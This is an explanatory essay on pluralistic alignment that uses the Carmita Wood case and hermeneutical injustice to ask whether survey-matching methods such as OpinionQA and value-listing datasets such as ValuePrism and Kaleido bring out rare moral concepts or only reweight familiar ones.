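# Whether pluralistic alignment brings out rare moral concepts or only reweights familiar ones

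## What it would take for a method to bring out a missing moral concept

Pluralistic alignment is a line of research that tries to make AI systems reflect many human values and viewpoints instead of one averaged preference. Most of the work concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then tune it on instructions, examples and ratings of its answers, a stage called post-training. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a common complaint that the standard post-training methods fit the model to the preference of an average rater, and so treat disagreement among people as noise.

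Researchers have proposed several improvements, all meant to make models' answers more varied. It is less clear how the answers would vary. A model might start to use moral concepts that it hardly ever used before, or it might use the familiar ones in new proportions. The difference matters most to people whose situation the familiar concepts describe badly. Philosophers were arguing about such people well before chatbots existed, and one of their standard examples is a woman named Carmita Wood.

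### Carmita Wood and hermeneutical injustice

In the 1970s, Wood worked in Cornell University's nuclear physics department, where her supervisor kept touching her. According to Time, Cornell refused her request for a transfer, and she resigned. She then claimed unemployment benefits. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker writes that the application form asked why Wood had left, but none of the options fitted and she could only give personal reasons. Berenstain retells this account critically in *White Feminist Gaslighting*.

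*Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975) is a press release of 3 April 1975 from the campaign that followed. It reports that the New York State Unemployment Service had turned Wood down because her reasons were "personal" and "non-compelling". It is also one of the earliest printed texts to contain the phrase "sexual harassment".

Fricker calls what happened to Wood hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice. People suffer it when prejudice has left the shared vocabulary without the concepts they need to make sense of their experience. A gap in the vocabulary is not enough to make an injustice. When someone has a medical condition that affects their social behaviour and that nobody yet understands, Fricker calls it bad luck. (The philosopher Shelley Tremain disputes the example, arguing that ableism produces such gaps quite reliably.) Wood's case was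 an injustice, in Fricker's view, because women lacked a name for their experience as a result of having an unequal part in making the shared concepts.

Critics have since amended this account. Fricker wrote that Wood could not make adequate sense of her treatment even to herself, but Berenstain points out that Fricker took this from a retelling by the writer Susan Brownmiller and cited nothing in Wood's own words. In the transcripts of her hearing, Wood called the supervisor a "dirty old man" and said he treated women as inferior beings. Before she left, she had also complained about him to his superior, who dismissed the complaint.

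The complaint seems the better evidence, since by the time of a hearing Wood may have taken some of her phrasing from the activists helping her. It shows that she recognised a wrong and expected someone in authority to act on it. It does not quite show that she saw her case as one of a general kind, an idea that may have come from comparing stories. The press release also quotes Janet Oestreich, a 23-year-old bartender and waitress who was harassed by customers and could not afford to offend them because she lived on tips. Harassment by a boss in a physics department and by a drunk at a bar look like separate problems until someone compares them.

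Still, the critics' larger point doesn't depend on Wood. Berenstain quotes oral histories in which Black domestic workers describe this same use of power. One of them, Mabel Lincoln, said that a working woman would be "called out of your name and asked out of your clothes". Lincoln understood what was happening and could describe it, but she had no audience among people who write forms. Kristie Dotson argues that oppressed people often put their experience into words easily, but their hearers rely on biased concepts and fail to take up what they say. Gaile Pohlhaus goes further and describes hearers who could learn the better concepts but refuse to, which she calls willful hermeneutical ignorance.

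*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) summarises José Medina's view that people can lack a label for their situation, but can also express themselves in a style that others do not take seriously. Lincoln's sentence does not look like an entry in a list of values, so somebody compiling such a list could easily overlook it.

A moral concept can be missing because nobody has named it, or because the dominant vocabulary lacks it even though some people have had it for generations.

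### Three kinds of pluralism and one question

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things people might mean by a pluralistic model. To see how they differ, suppose someone had built a language model in 1974 and a secretary asked it, "My supervisor keeps putting his hands on me. Is he doing anything wrong?" Suppose too (the numbers are invented) that seven in ten people at the time would have called this flirting and most of the rest would have called it bad manners. One in 500 would have said that he was abusing his power over her livelihood and that the employer must stop him.

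Distributional pluralism aims for a model to give each answer to a question as often as a stated population does. The 1974 model would tell the secretary seven times in ten that the man was flirting. The rare answer would turn up once in 500 attempts, so if she asked ten times she would have about a 2% chance of seeing it. Sorensen and colleagues name this proportionality as a limitation, mainly because common but harmful opinions will come out often. It also means that uncommon but useful opinions will rarely come out, even when the method works perfectly.

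Under Overton pluralism, a model should present every reasonable answer to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. The secretary would then read that some people regard the behaviour as flirting and others as bad manners.

Whether she would also read about abuse of power depends on where someone drew the boundary, which is itself a hard problem. One in 500 is too small a share to count as a swath. The answer might be included because of the evidence for it, but only if someone had first proposed it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest one procedure, which is to survey a population, group responses with similar meanings, and drop groups with too little support. The grouping may merge a rare answer with "bad manners", since both express disapproval,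 or the threshold may remove it.

Steerable pluralism aims for a model that faithfully adopts a perspective, group or value when told to. The model receives the question *x* and an attribute *a* from a set *A* of permitted attributes, and its answer should be consistent with *a* or follow from it. If the secretary asked for the view of a domestic worker with forty years of service, she might get something close to what Mabel Lincoln said. This looks the most promising of the three for a rare concept, but it requires that the designers allowed the attribute, that the training text included people like Lincoln, and that the secretary thought to ask for one. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broadly defined attributes risk stereotyping the people they stand for.

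None of the three definitions rules out a new moral concept. But to build or test a model under any of them, someone has to choose a set of answers or attributes, usually in advance. A method's category set is the fixed list of answers, values or viewpoints that it counts, samples from or scores. In Wood's case, the category set was the list of reasons on the form.

### Concepts, and the four places where one can be

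A concept, in the sense that matters here, is a way of sorting cases that affects what people should do about them, and it is easily confused with a word or an opinion. In the press release, for example, Wood compared pinching, leering and propositions at work to poor lighting, safety hazards and insufficient ventilation. Anyone who accepts the comparison treats the behaviour as a working condition rather than a matter of private manners. It is then the employer's business, and quitting over it is about as reasonable as quitting over bad air. Calling the same behaviour "personal" classes it as private manners, which implies that nobody owes Wood anything.

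A person can have a concept without having the standard word for it, as Lincoln did, and a student can recite a term's definition without being able to apply it to a case. Having a concept is also different from having a particular opinion about when it applies. Two people who disagree about whether a remark was harassment must both have the concept to disagree about it. If a model used to side with one of them in 80% of its answers and now does so in half, its opinions have shifted, but it has the same concepts as before.

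For a given model and method, a moral concept can then be in one of four positions. The labels for these positions are working terms for comparing methods and are not established in the literature.

| Position | What it means for a language model | In the Wood case |
|---|---|---|
| In the category set | The method already counts, samples or scores it | "Personal reasons" |
| Latent | The model can use it correctly when prompted but seldom produces it unprompted | Abuse of power by a boss, if officials would have understood it once someone raised it |
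| Absent | People have named it, or at least put it into words, but the model cannot use it unless someone explains it | What Lincoln and women like her had long been saying, if officials had never learned it |
| Unarticulated | Nobody has yet named it, although some people's experience calls for it | Sexual harassment before 1975, as Fricker tells the story |

Fricker and her critics disagree about the "if" clauses in the last column. Fricker puts the concept of sexual harassment in the bottom row, because she thinks nobody had it until the women at Cornell named it. If Berenstain is right, it belonged one row up, because Black women already had the concept and officials at the unemployment office did not. Pohlhaus's account of willful ignorance suggests the latent row, because the hearers she describes could use the concept if they cared to. The history probably includes some of each, since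 many officials were involved. The remedy depends on the row. If officials refuse to use a concept, people need to put pressure on them. If officials have never learned it, someone needs to teach them. If nobody has named it, people need something like the speak-out that the Cornell activists held that May. Time lists secretaries, mailroom clerks, filmmakers, factory workers and waitresses among those who told their stories there.

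Reweighting changes how often a model uses concepts already in the category set. Surfacing brings into the model's output a moral concept that was not in the set and that the model did not normally use. Only latent, absent or unarticulated concepts can surface. Raising a listed minority view from 2% to 20% of answers is reweighting, and may be well worth doing, but it does not add a concept. Similarly, a more representative sample of claimants would only have given New York State a better estimate of how many people quit for personal reasons.

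If a user names a rare concept in the prompt and the model then uses it, the user has introduced the concept. The model's use of it shows that the concept was latent, but not that the method would help someone who had never heard of it.

### From people to models

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) applies Fricker's idea to systems that generate text and images. It uses the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where such a system erases or misportrays marginalised groups because it lacks the cultural understanding to represent them. Its example comes from a blogger who looked at a slideshow made with the image generator Midjourney in 2023. The pictures show group selfies taken by an imaginary time traveller in various periods. Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors grin at the camera like Americans on holiday, and Spanish conquistadors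 smile next to Aztec warriors.

One slideshow from 2023 cannot show how often this happens, or whether it still does, but it illustrates a kind of error that is easy to miss. Kay and colleagues cite another distinction of Medina's, between groups that others do not see at all and groups that others see but misunderstand. The Aztec warriors are in the picture, so it would pass a check on whether the system depicts Aztecs. But the picture lacks any idea of how these people would have carried themselves in front of an invader, and a rater who always smiles for photographs may not notice. Kay and colleagues say that such misreadings escape both the developers' safety mechanisms and the preferences of the raters used in tuning.

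Their diagnosis has two parts. They hold that models lack the embodied and cultural knowledge that people get from living somewhere, which would make many concepts absent. They also worry that tuning a model towards one "neutral" voice, in practice the dominant one, suppresses voices that the base model had picked up. Concepts suppressed this way would be latent, and developers could try to preserve them. Both may be true of different concepts, but the remedies have little in common, so somebody would have to find out which applies before choosing one.

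Mollema adds a further category, "generative hermeneutical erasure", an injustice to people in their capacity to make sense of things together. It occurs when language models push concepts outside the Western mainstream to the statistical margins. Ignorance, as Kay and colleagues use the term, concerns misrepresentation, whereas erasure happens among users as they rely more and more on systems that explain everything in the majority's terms, until the users' own terms fall out of use.

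His main example is the thought of the Akan people of Ghana. They use *okra* for what gives life to the body, *sunsum* for an activating principle in the person, *mogya* for blood as the social nature of a human being, and *ntoro* for a spiritual inheritance from the father. On 7 July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT four questions that these concepts answer, among them "What gives life to the body?" and "How does fatherhood shape children?". He reports that no answer mentioned any of the four concepts. He grants that a language model can reproduce a definition of each term when asked, but considers this irrelevant because the model does not use them by default.

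This closely matches the standard description of latent concepts, but reciting a definition of *sunsum* does not prove an ability to apply it, so some of the four might be absent. The test was also informal. Mollema tried one system on one day, does not say how many times he repeated the test, and asked questions that contained no hint of Ghana. He also does not think that ChatGPT should give Akan answers by default, so it is hard to say what result would have counted as a pass. Finally, he predicts erasure, the loss of concepts among the people who hold them, but does not offer the relevant evidence, which would be a before-and-after study of Akan speakers.

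### The objection that the model has read everything

A natural reply is that a language model has been trained on far more moral vocabulary than any person could encounter. A current model's training data may well include Mabel Lincoln's published interview and books on Akan philosophy, none of which an unemployment clerk in 1975 had read.

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, give this reply a theoretical basis. They argue that values such as fairness are social objects. On this view, the meaning of fairness consists of its relations to everything else people connect with it, including their past disputes about it. The body of all text records those relations very well. A language model learns the statistical structure of that text, so a base model already holds the moral concepts of the society that wrote it, contradictions included. Post-training then "chisels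 away" at these concepts and leaves the values of whoever did the tuning. Ye and Moore also helped write the three definitions of pluralism above, so the argument comes from people who want pluralism. They object to the kind that consists of a list of values, each with one settled meaning.

If they are right, few concepts that appear in writing are absent from the model, and most of the missing ones are latent. This would be good news, because a latent concept can surface without anyone teaching it to the model. It would also count against the stronger claim that concepts have been erased, at least from the model itself.

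The argument is philosophical, and the paper reports no experiment. Its theory of meaning treats having a concept as largely a matter of having the right statistical relations, so a model trained on text acquires concepts fairly easily. An experiment could test the separate question of whether the model can apply one of those concepts to a new case. Pock and colleagues also concede an exception that matters a great deal here, which is that cultures with strong oral traditions, and small communities that have left little text, get lost among the other voices.

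The objection is even weaker on what models say unprompted. Mollema observes that language models give different views only when the user presses for them, which requires the user to know enough to ask. This seems right, and it is the main reason the size of the training text does not settle the question. A reader who lacks the name of a subject can have a hard time finding it in a library catalogue. A chatbot is better in this respect, because a person can describe her situation in her own words and may get the name back. Anyone who typed in Wood's story today would surely get "sexual harassment" in the first line, because it has long been the ordinary term. The outcome is less certain when an ordinary word and a rare concept both roughly fit, as with "flirting" in 1974.

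Concepts that nobody has named are not in the training text, though the raw material for them may be, just as many separate complaints about supervisors existed before 1975. Perhaps a model could find the pattern in such material. Kay and colleagues hope for something similar. They note that these systems differ greatly from people and may be less bound by existing interpretations, and they suggest that talking with one could help people articulate experiences they cannot yet express. They add that this would not replace people meeting and organising, and they report no test of the proposal.

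### Four questions for any method

Whether a given method surfaces anything is therefore a matter of detail, and the details come down to four questions.

1. **Where do the categories come from?** A method that matches survey answers inherits them from whoever wrote the questionnaire. Others get theirs from raters, from philosophers' lists, from members of the public, or from a language model. The last source deserves some suspicion, since a model that seldom produces a concept unprompted will probably leave it off the list too.

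2. **Can a new category enter, and at which step?** New York's form evidently had no option that fitted Wood. A free-text box would have let her describe what happened, but if a clerk then coded her answer under "personal", the box would have made no difference. So it is not enough that people can write what they like at the start. Their categories have to get through the later steps as well.

3. **Does a rare concept survive aggregation?** Averaging, clustering, minimum thresholds and proportional sampling can each remove one or make it too infrequent for any user to meet. They do this without anybody's ill will, and often for sensible reasons, because most rare answers in a survey are typing errors or jokes.

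4. **Has anyone measured it?** The evidence would have to show how often the model used the concept unprompted before the method and how often afterwards, with a check that the prompt did not supply it. Somebody who has the concept would also need to judge the answers. A rater who thinks that Wood's supervisor was flirting will score a model's remark about abuse of power as a misunderstanding.

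## Matching survey answers: OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Distributional pluralism is the easiest kind to measure because pollsters already ask thousands of people the same multiple-choice questions and publish how many chose each answer. A researcher can give a language model the same questionnaire and check how far its answers are from the public's. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism pursued and the population the model was compared with. Some papers do more than one thing, so there were 38 entries, 18 of them distributional.

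### From a questionnaire to a distance

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people how high a priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. Jo (2026) reports in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% chose "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2% chose "a lower priority" and 3.9% chose "should not be done". The model should match these shares.

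The model receives the question with the four options lettered A to D. One query is enough, because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The researcher takes the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", ignores all other tokens, and scales the four numbers up so that they add to 1.

That leaves two lists of shares to compare. The simplest measure is the total variation distance:

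TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose option *i*, and qᵢ is the model's probability for the same option. The distance is half the sum of the gaps between pᵢ and qᵢ across all the options. It is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If a model gave 90% to "a top priority" and 10% to "important", the gaps would be 36.2, 24.0, 8.2 and 3.9 percentage points, so its distance from the public would be about 0.36.

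Total variation ignores the order of the options. If everybody in a survey answered "a great deal", a model that always said "a fair amount" would score as badly as one that always said "not at all". *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which is larger when answers are three steps apart on the scale than when they are one step apart. Other papers use different measures, such as Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance in *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asia. The choice of measure can change which model scores best, but it doesn't affect the problem of missing concepts, because all these measures start from the same two lists.

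### What the two datasets found

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 Pew polls run between 2017 and 2021. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the models' answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, widowed people and Mormons.

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Post-training, which is supposed to bring models closer to people, often made the match worse. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the most recent model in the test, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and it gave approval of Joe Biden about that much probability. Democrats disagree with one another much more than that. Telling a model to answer as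 a member of a group usually improved the match a little, but the groups it had represented worst were still represented less well than the others.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison across countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one model, made by their employer, Anthropic. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring its answers closer to those of people who speak those languages.

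Naming a country in the prompt changed the model's answers, but tended to change them too much. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42.1% said it is morally acceptable. By default, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked how someone from Russia would respond, it gave that answer 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%.

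All these models are several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but the problem they document is real. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, Anthropic's model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. A very common opinion had nearly disappeared from the model's answers. Matching the survey would bring it back, which would be a clear improvement, but this would be pure reweighting, since the pollsters had listed the opinion and the model already gave it some probability.

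New categories enter this process early, while Pew's staff are developing the questions. According to Santurkar and colleagues, the staff choose topics by following public affairs, test the wording in focus groups, and often begin with open-ended questions to find out which answers they should offer. Someone at that stage reads what people write in their own words, and can notice that many of them are describing the same thing. OpinionQA contains 21 questions on sexual harassment, a phrase that would have meant little to the officials who turned down Carmita Wood. In one of them, Pew asks how much of a problem it is that women claim to have experienced harassment or assault that did not occur. The concept is now so familiar that pollsters can ask about its misuse. Decades of activism, court cases and journalism brought it into the questionnaire, and training a model on the finished dataset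 begins only after that work is done.

### Getting models to match

Much later work tries to close the gap that these datasets revealed, some of it by changing how researchers question the model. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting a distribution from a model. They read off the letter probabilities, as before, asked the model to write 30 answers in a row as if it were polling 30 people, and asked it to state the percentages directly.

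They first tried this on a biased coin. They told the model how often the coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the given figure, even though it could repeat the figure correctly and write a plausible run of 30 flips.

The same thing happened with opinions. Meister and colleagues used 100 questions each from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, plus a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. They asked each model to answer as a particular group, sometimes after showing it that group's answers to similar questions. The table gives some of the average total variation distances (lower is better).

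| Method | Distance from the group's answers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus, stating percentages | 0.226 |
| GPT-4, stating percentages | 0.229 |
| GPT-4, writing 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Every option equally likely, with no model at all | 0.363 |
| GPT-4, letter probabilities | 0.550 |

GPT-4's letter probabilities were less accurate than giving every option an equal share. Imitating a group by writing out 30 answers was also less accurate than stating the group's percentages, by 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 44% for Opus. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

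This looks a bit like a latent concept, since a model might correctly report that 10% of a group holds some view and then almost never express it. But Meister and colleagues gave the model the view as one of the options. Their experiment measures how well models handle the frequency of a listed answer, but not whether they would have produced that answer without the list.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) followed this up in *Speak vs. Know*, using three open models and the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the largest stated percentage differed from the one the model itself would have given. They proposed using a weighted average of the stated percentages and the letter probabilities. Across six models and three datasets, this raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, while the distance from human opinion grew from 28.8% to 33.8%.

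Liu and colleagues also found that, out of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia had the second most similar answers to the percentages stated by OLMo, a model that had seen almost no Mongolian text. They attribute this to Mongolians' answers being spread almost evenly over the options, as the model's also tend to be. They don't rule out that OLMo shares Mongolian opinions, but the similarity score isn't enough to show that it does.

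Other researchers correct the shares afterwards. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, fitted regressions that use the share a model gives an option to predict the share people give it. In their illustration, a model puts the share of people who trust doctors and nurses "a lot" at 60%, when the real figure is 25%. With enough such pairs, a regression can correct for a model's tendency to overstate large shares. This improved the match in about 95% of the combinations of model, survey and method they tried, by 16.3% on average, but made it worse for some groups. Because the regressions use only the numbers and not the text of the options, they can hardly add a new option.

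The remaining approach is to train the model itself. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) describes a survey dataset 6.5 times larger than earlier ones. Training on it cut the Wasserstein distance by 32 to 46% compared with the best existing methods. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) proposes another way to train models to match the distribution of survey responses, and covers the case where a new question has only a few responses so far. Jo trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 70% of OpinionQA, and its average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen in training.

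The methods work by their own measure. Models can learn to give listed answers in roughly the same proportions as survey respondents, and the skill carries over to new questions on similar subjects.

### A workplace survey with the wrong options

The figures in this example are invented. In 1974 a pollster asks 1,000 office workers what they think of a boss who keeps putting his arm round his secretary. The possible answers are "friendly", which 500 people choose, "rude", which 300 choose, and "no problem", which 200 choose.

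A language model initially assigns probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% to three answers that 50%, 30% and 20% of survey respondents chose. The gaps are 30, 20 and 10 points, so the total variation distance is 0.30. After training, the model's probabilities match the survey percentages, and the distance is zero, the lowest possible value.

But suppose many of the 300 people who chose "rude" thought the boss was taking advantage of his power over the secretary's job. The pollster didn't offer that answer, so they picked the closest one. The model has learned how many people chose "rude" but not what they meant by it.

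A perfect match on the total can hide other errors too. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still matches the overall figure of 50% exactly, so its distance is zero for the whole population but 0.6 for each group. In the office example, the model might have the secretaries calling the boss friendly and the bosses calling him rude. Checking each group separately would catch this mistake but not the missing answer, because no group had the chance to give it.

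An obvious remedy is to add a fourth option, "other, please specify". Suppose 40 people (4%) choose it, and most of them write that the secretary can't object without risking her job. The remaining answers are 480 "friendly", 290 "rude" and 190 "no problem". The table shows the target in per cent for each way an analyst could treat those 40 answers, and how far a model would be from it if it still gave 50%, 30% and 20%.

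| What the analyst does with "other" | Friendly | Rude | No problem | Other | Model's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops it | 50.0 | 30.2 | 19.8 | none | 0.002 |
| Recodes it as "rude" | 48 | 33 | 19 | none | 0.03 |
| Keeps it as an option | 48 | 29 | 19 | 4 | 0.04 |

If the analyst drops the forty answers and rescales the rest, the target is almost exactly what it was before. The old model again matches it almost perfectly, so including the box makes practically no difference to the result.

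Recoding is in a way worse for the forty people, though it seems kinder because they did disapprove. Further training will now make the model say "rude" more often, based on the answers of people who considered that word and rejected it.

Keeping "other" as an option records how many people chose it, but the model only has to produce the letter D 4% of the time, without specifying what the other answer is. The incentive to do even this is weak, because a model that never chooses "other" is only 0.04 away from the target, while the best model that Meister and colleagues tested was 0.226 away on average. Anyone improving that model would sensibly work on the more common answers first.

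The analyst could instead read the forty answers, see what most of them have in common, and offer "abusing his position" as an option next time. A model could then learn to give that answer at the right rate. That would be a good outcome, but the analyst, not the model, would have brought the concept out.

Letting the model answer freely doesn't avoid the problem if someone then sorts its answers into the survey's options. Some methods compared in *Survey Response Generation* (2025) have a model write an open-ended answer and then classify the text in this way. If the model wrote that the boss was exploiting his position, the classifier would have to label the answer "rude" or one of the other options.

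Many OpinionQA questions let people refuse to answer, which raises a choice like the one about "other". Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the distance and compare them separately, because "refused" has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". This is reasonable for a scale, but it means that a person who refuses because none of the answers fits has no effect on the main score.

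### Why the score is silent about unlisted concepts

The example generalises to any training procedure whose loss, the number it is designed to minimise, depends on a model only through the shares it gives to fixed options. Any two models with the same shares then have the same loss, whatever else they would write. One might tell a secretary that her boss is abusing his power, and the other might tell her to take his behaviour as a compliment. If both answer the questionnaire in the same proportions, their losses are equal, so the loss neither rewards a new concept nor rules one out.

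This follows from how the loss is computed, but the transcripts that Durmus and colleagues publish illustrate what the score leaves out. They asked Anthropic's model whether banning Muslim women from wearing head scarves in public places was a good or bad idea. The model chose "bad idea" and explained that women should be free to practise their religion and choose their own clothes. Another model might choose "bad idea" because a ban would humiliate people, or because it would keep some girls out of school. These moral reasons have different implications for other cases, but they all count as the same answer, B.

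The claim concerns only the loss. Training could still change a model's vocabulary, because it changes the same internal weights that the model uses to write everything else. A concept that nobody listed might also help a model indirectly. A model with a concept of how much a waitress depends on her boss's goodwill might better predict which workers choose "no problem". The loss would then reward the model for having the concept, but not for mentioning it.

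The result also depends on ignoring every token except the option letters. If the loss instead uses the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary, it penalizes any probability on tokens other than the listed letters. The model then learns to answer survey questions with only a letter. The researchers want this, but the loss does discourage fuller answers in that setting.

Jo's second experiment uses questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess how 100 people answered an open question. One question is "Besides books, name something people read," and the answers in the data are magazines (49 people), newspapers (43), road signs (4) and billboards (2). Training shifts the model's probability towards these answers and away from all others.

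A moral version of the game would reward a rare concept if even a few respondents had mentioned it and whoever cleaned the data had kept their answers. It would penalise a concept that no respondent had mentioned. The four answers about reading account for only 98 of the 100 people, so the list omits what the other two said. Open answers still give a rare concept a chance of being counted, which is one reason some researchers build their profiles from the reasons people write in their own words.

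### Whether the training changes what a model writes

A defender of survey matching could accept all this and still hope that a model trained to give weight to minority answers on a questionnaire might also give more weight to unusual views in conversation. Some of those views may come with their own concepts.

The hope only makes sense for methods that retrain the model. Kambhatla and colleagues correct the shares after the model has produced them, and Liu and colleagues average two sets of shares, so neither method changes what the model writes. Retraining could change it as a side effect, but Santurkar and colleagues list as a limitation that it is an open question whether opinions measured by multiple choice also appear when a model writes freely. They cite early evidence that the liberal lean does, but a model could change which side it takes without using any new concepts.

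Jo's study comes closest to a test because it looks at how the trained models behave on unrelated tasks. The models remained coherent and useful, but their outputs changed in ways that Jo calls unpredictable. The model trained on *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

That is weak evidence against the hope. Jo used one very small model and trained it on *Family Feud* answers a word or two long, which may be enough to explain why it stopped writing well. The training on OpinionQA was different, so it may not cause the same loss of creativity. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that training on survey answers has no side effects, or only good ones.

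No published study appears to have checked whether training a model to match survey answer shares changes the moral concepts in its free text. The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could describe a few dozen situations like the secretary's to a model before and after the training, and have people who know such situations well read the answers. With a model as small as Jo's, computing would probably cost less than paying the readers.

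## Listing values with a language model: ValuePrism and Kaleido

Someone has to think of the few options that fit in a poll question. By 2023 a language model could list plausible moral considerations for almost any situation in seconds, so researchers tried having a model write the lists. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe what they call the first large-scale attempt. (Taylor Sorensen also led the paper that defined the three kinds of pluralism.) They had OpenAI's GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on thousands of everyday actions, published the lists as a dataset called ValuePrism, and trained a smaller model, Kaleido, to write such lists. GPT-4 is long out of date, but other researchers still use the dataset.

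### From a situation to a list

The situations came from visitors to the website of Delphi, an earlier program that passed moral judgment on short descriptions of actions. Visitors typed in about 1.3 million between 2021 and 2023. Sorensen and colleagues used a language model to remove entries that were not actions or had nothing to do with morality, and reduced toxic and sexual material to about 5%, which left 31,000 situations. These are a fair sample of what people submitted to Delphi, which is not quite the same as the moral problems they have. The largest cluster, with 732 situations, is about stealing bread to relieve hunger. The clusters about killing a bear and the trolley problem have 68 each.

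GPT-4 then received each situation with definitions of values, rights and duties. Values are goods or ideals that people pursue, such as happiness or justice. Rights are claims that people have against others, and duties are obligations to others. GPT-4 had to list every value, right and duty that might be relevant, even if some conflicted, briefly explain each one, and note whether it supported the action, opposed it or could do either. For example, honesty opposes telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, while the friend's well-being supports it. Generating the whole dataset cost $1,043.80.

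ValuePrism has about 98,000 values, 49,000 rights and 72,000 duties, or 218,000 items in all, which is roughly seven per situation. Most are repeats, and only about 4,200 values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties are unique. Even these figures count different wordings of the same concept separately, so the duty to be honest, the duty to be truthful and the duty to tell the truth are three entries.

Kaleido learned four tasks from these lists: proposing an item for a situation, judging whether an item is relevant, identifying whether it supports the action, and explaining why. To write a full list, it generates 100 candidates and scores each for relevance. Starting with the most relevant, it keeps an item only if its score is above a threshold and it is not too similar, in wording or meaning, to one already kept. The final list usually has about eight items.

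A rare concept could in principle enter when GPT-4 writes the lists, because GPT-4 isn't limited to fixed options as in a questionnaire. The later steps make rare concepts less likely to reach the final lists. Kaleido learned to judge relevance from examples in which the relevant items were those GPT-4 had listed for a situation and the irrelevant items came from its lists for other situations. As Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, this makes the relevance score closer to a prediction of what GPT-4 would have listed. (Its correlation with the share of people who found an item relevant was between 0.25 and 0.31.) They also set the thresholds so that the final lists would resemble GPT-4's as closely as possible. If a rare concept is worded much like a common one, the common one will probably score higher, so the filter will drop the rare one as a repeat.

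Carmita Wood's concept, harassment, is now familiar enough that Kaleido lists a right not to be subjected to it when a driver honks ten times at someone who cut them off. Kaleido is worse at picking up the abuse of power that made her case serious. For "gambling with my boss", it lists professionalism, loyalty, personal enjoyment, financial well-being, a right to a safe and professional workplace, autonomy, a duty to keep the relationship professional and a duty to uphold company policies. These are all reasonable, but the list leaves out the boss's power over the employee, who may not feel free to refuse the game or to win it.

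### What the raters were asked

For the first check, three crowdworkers each reviewed the lists for about 3,000 situations, a tenth of the dataset. They unanimously rated 91% of the items good and unanimously accepted the label for support or opposition in 87% of cases.

The standard for "good" was modest. Raters were told to accept an item if someone else could find it reasonable, even if they disagreed with it, and that it was fine to find no bad examples. Individual raters said "good" 97% of the time. If three raters did so independently, all three would agree on about 91% of items, which matches the study's result. Raters hardly ever objected to the same item, and their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.04, though Sorensen and colleagues point out that this measure tends to be low when nearly all answers are the same. The 91% shows little more than that GPT-4 rarely wrote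 nonsense.

Raters could tick a box under each list to report missing values, rights or duties, and had space to write a few words. They made a suggestion 0.35% of the time.

Sorensen and colleagues also searched the dataset for 41 rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found all but one, protection from arbitrary interference with a person's privacy, home or correspondence. Since a right to privacy appears in the paper's examples from ValuePrism, the omission is probably a search error. The dataset therefore covers established rights very well, but a list is unlikely to miss rights that governments wrote down in 1948.

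For another study, Sorensen and colleagues recruited 613 people in the United States, aiming to include as many members of marginalised groups as they could. The participants reviewed 683 items from 100 situations and personally agreed with 81% of them. The study found no statistically significant differences between groups.

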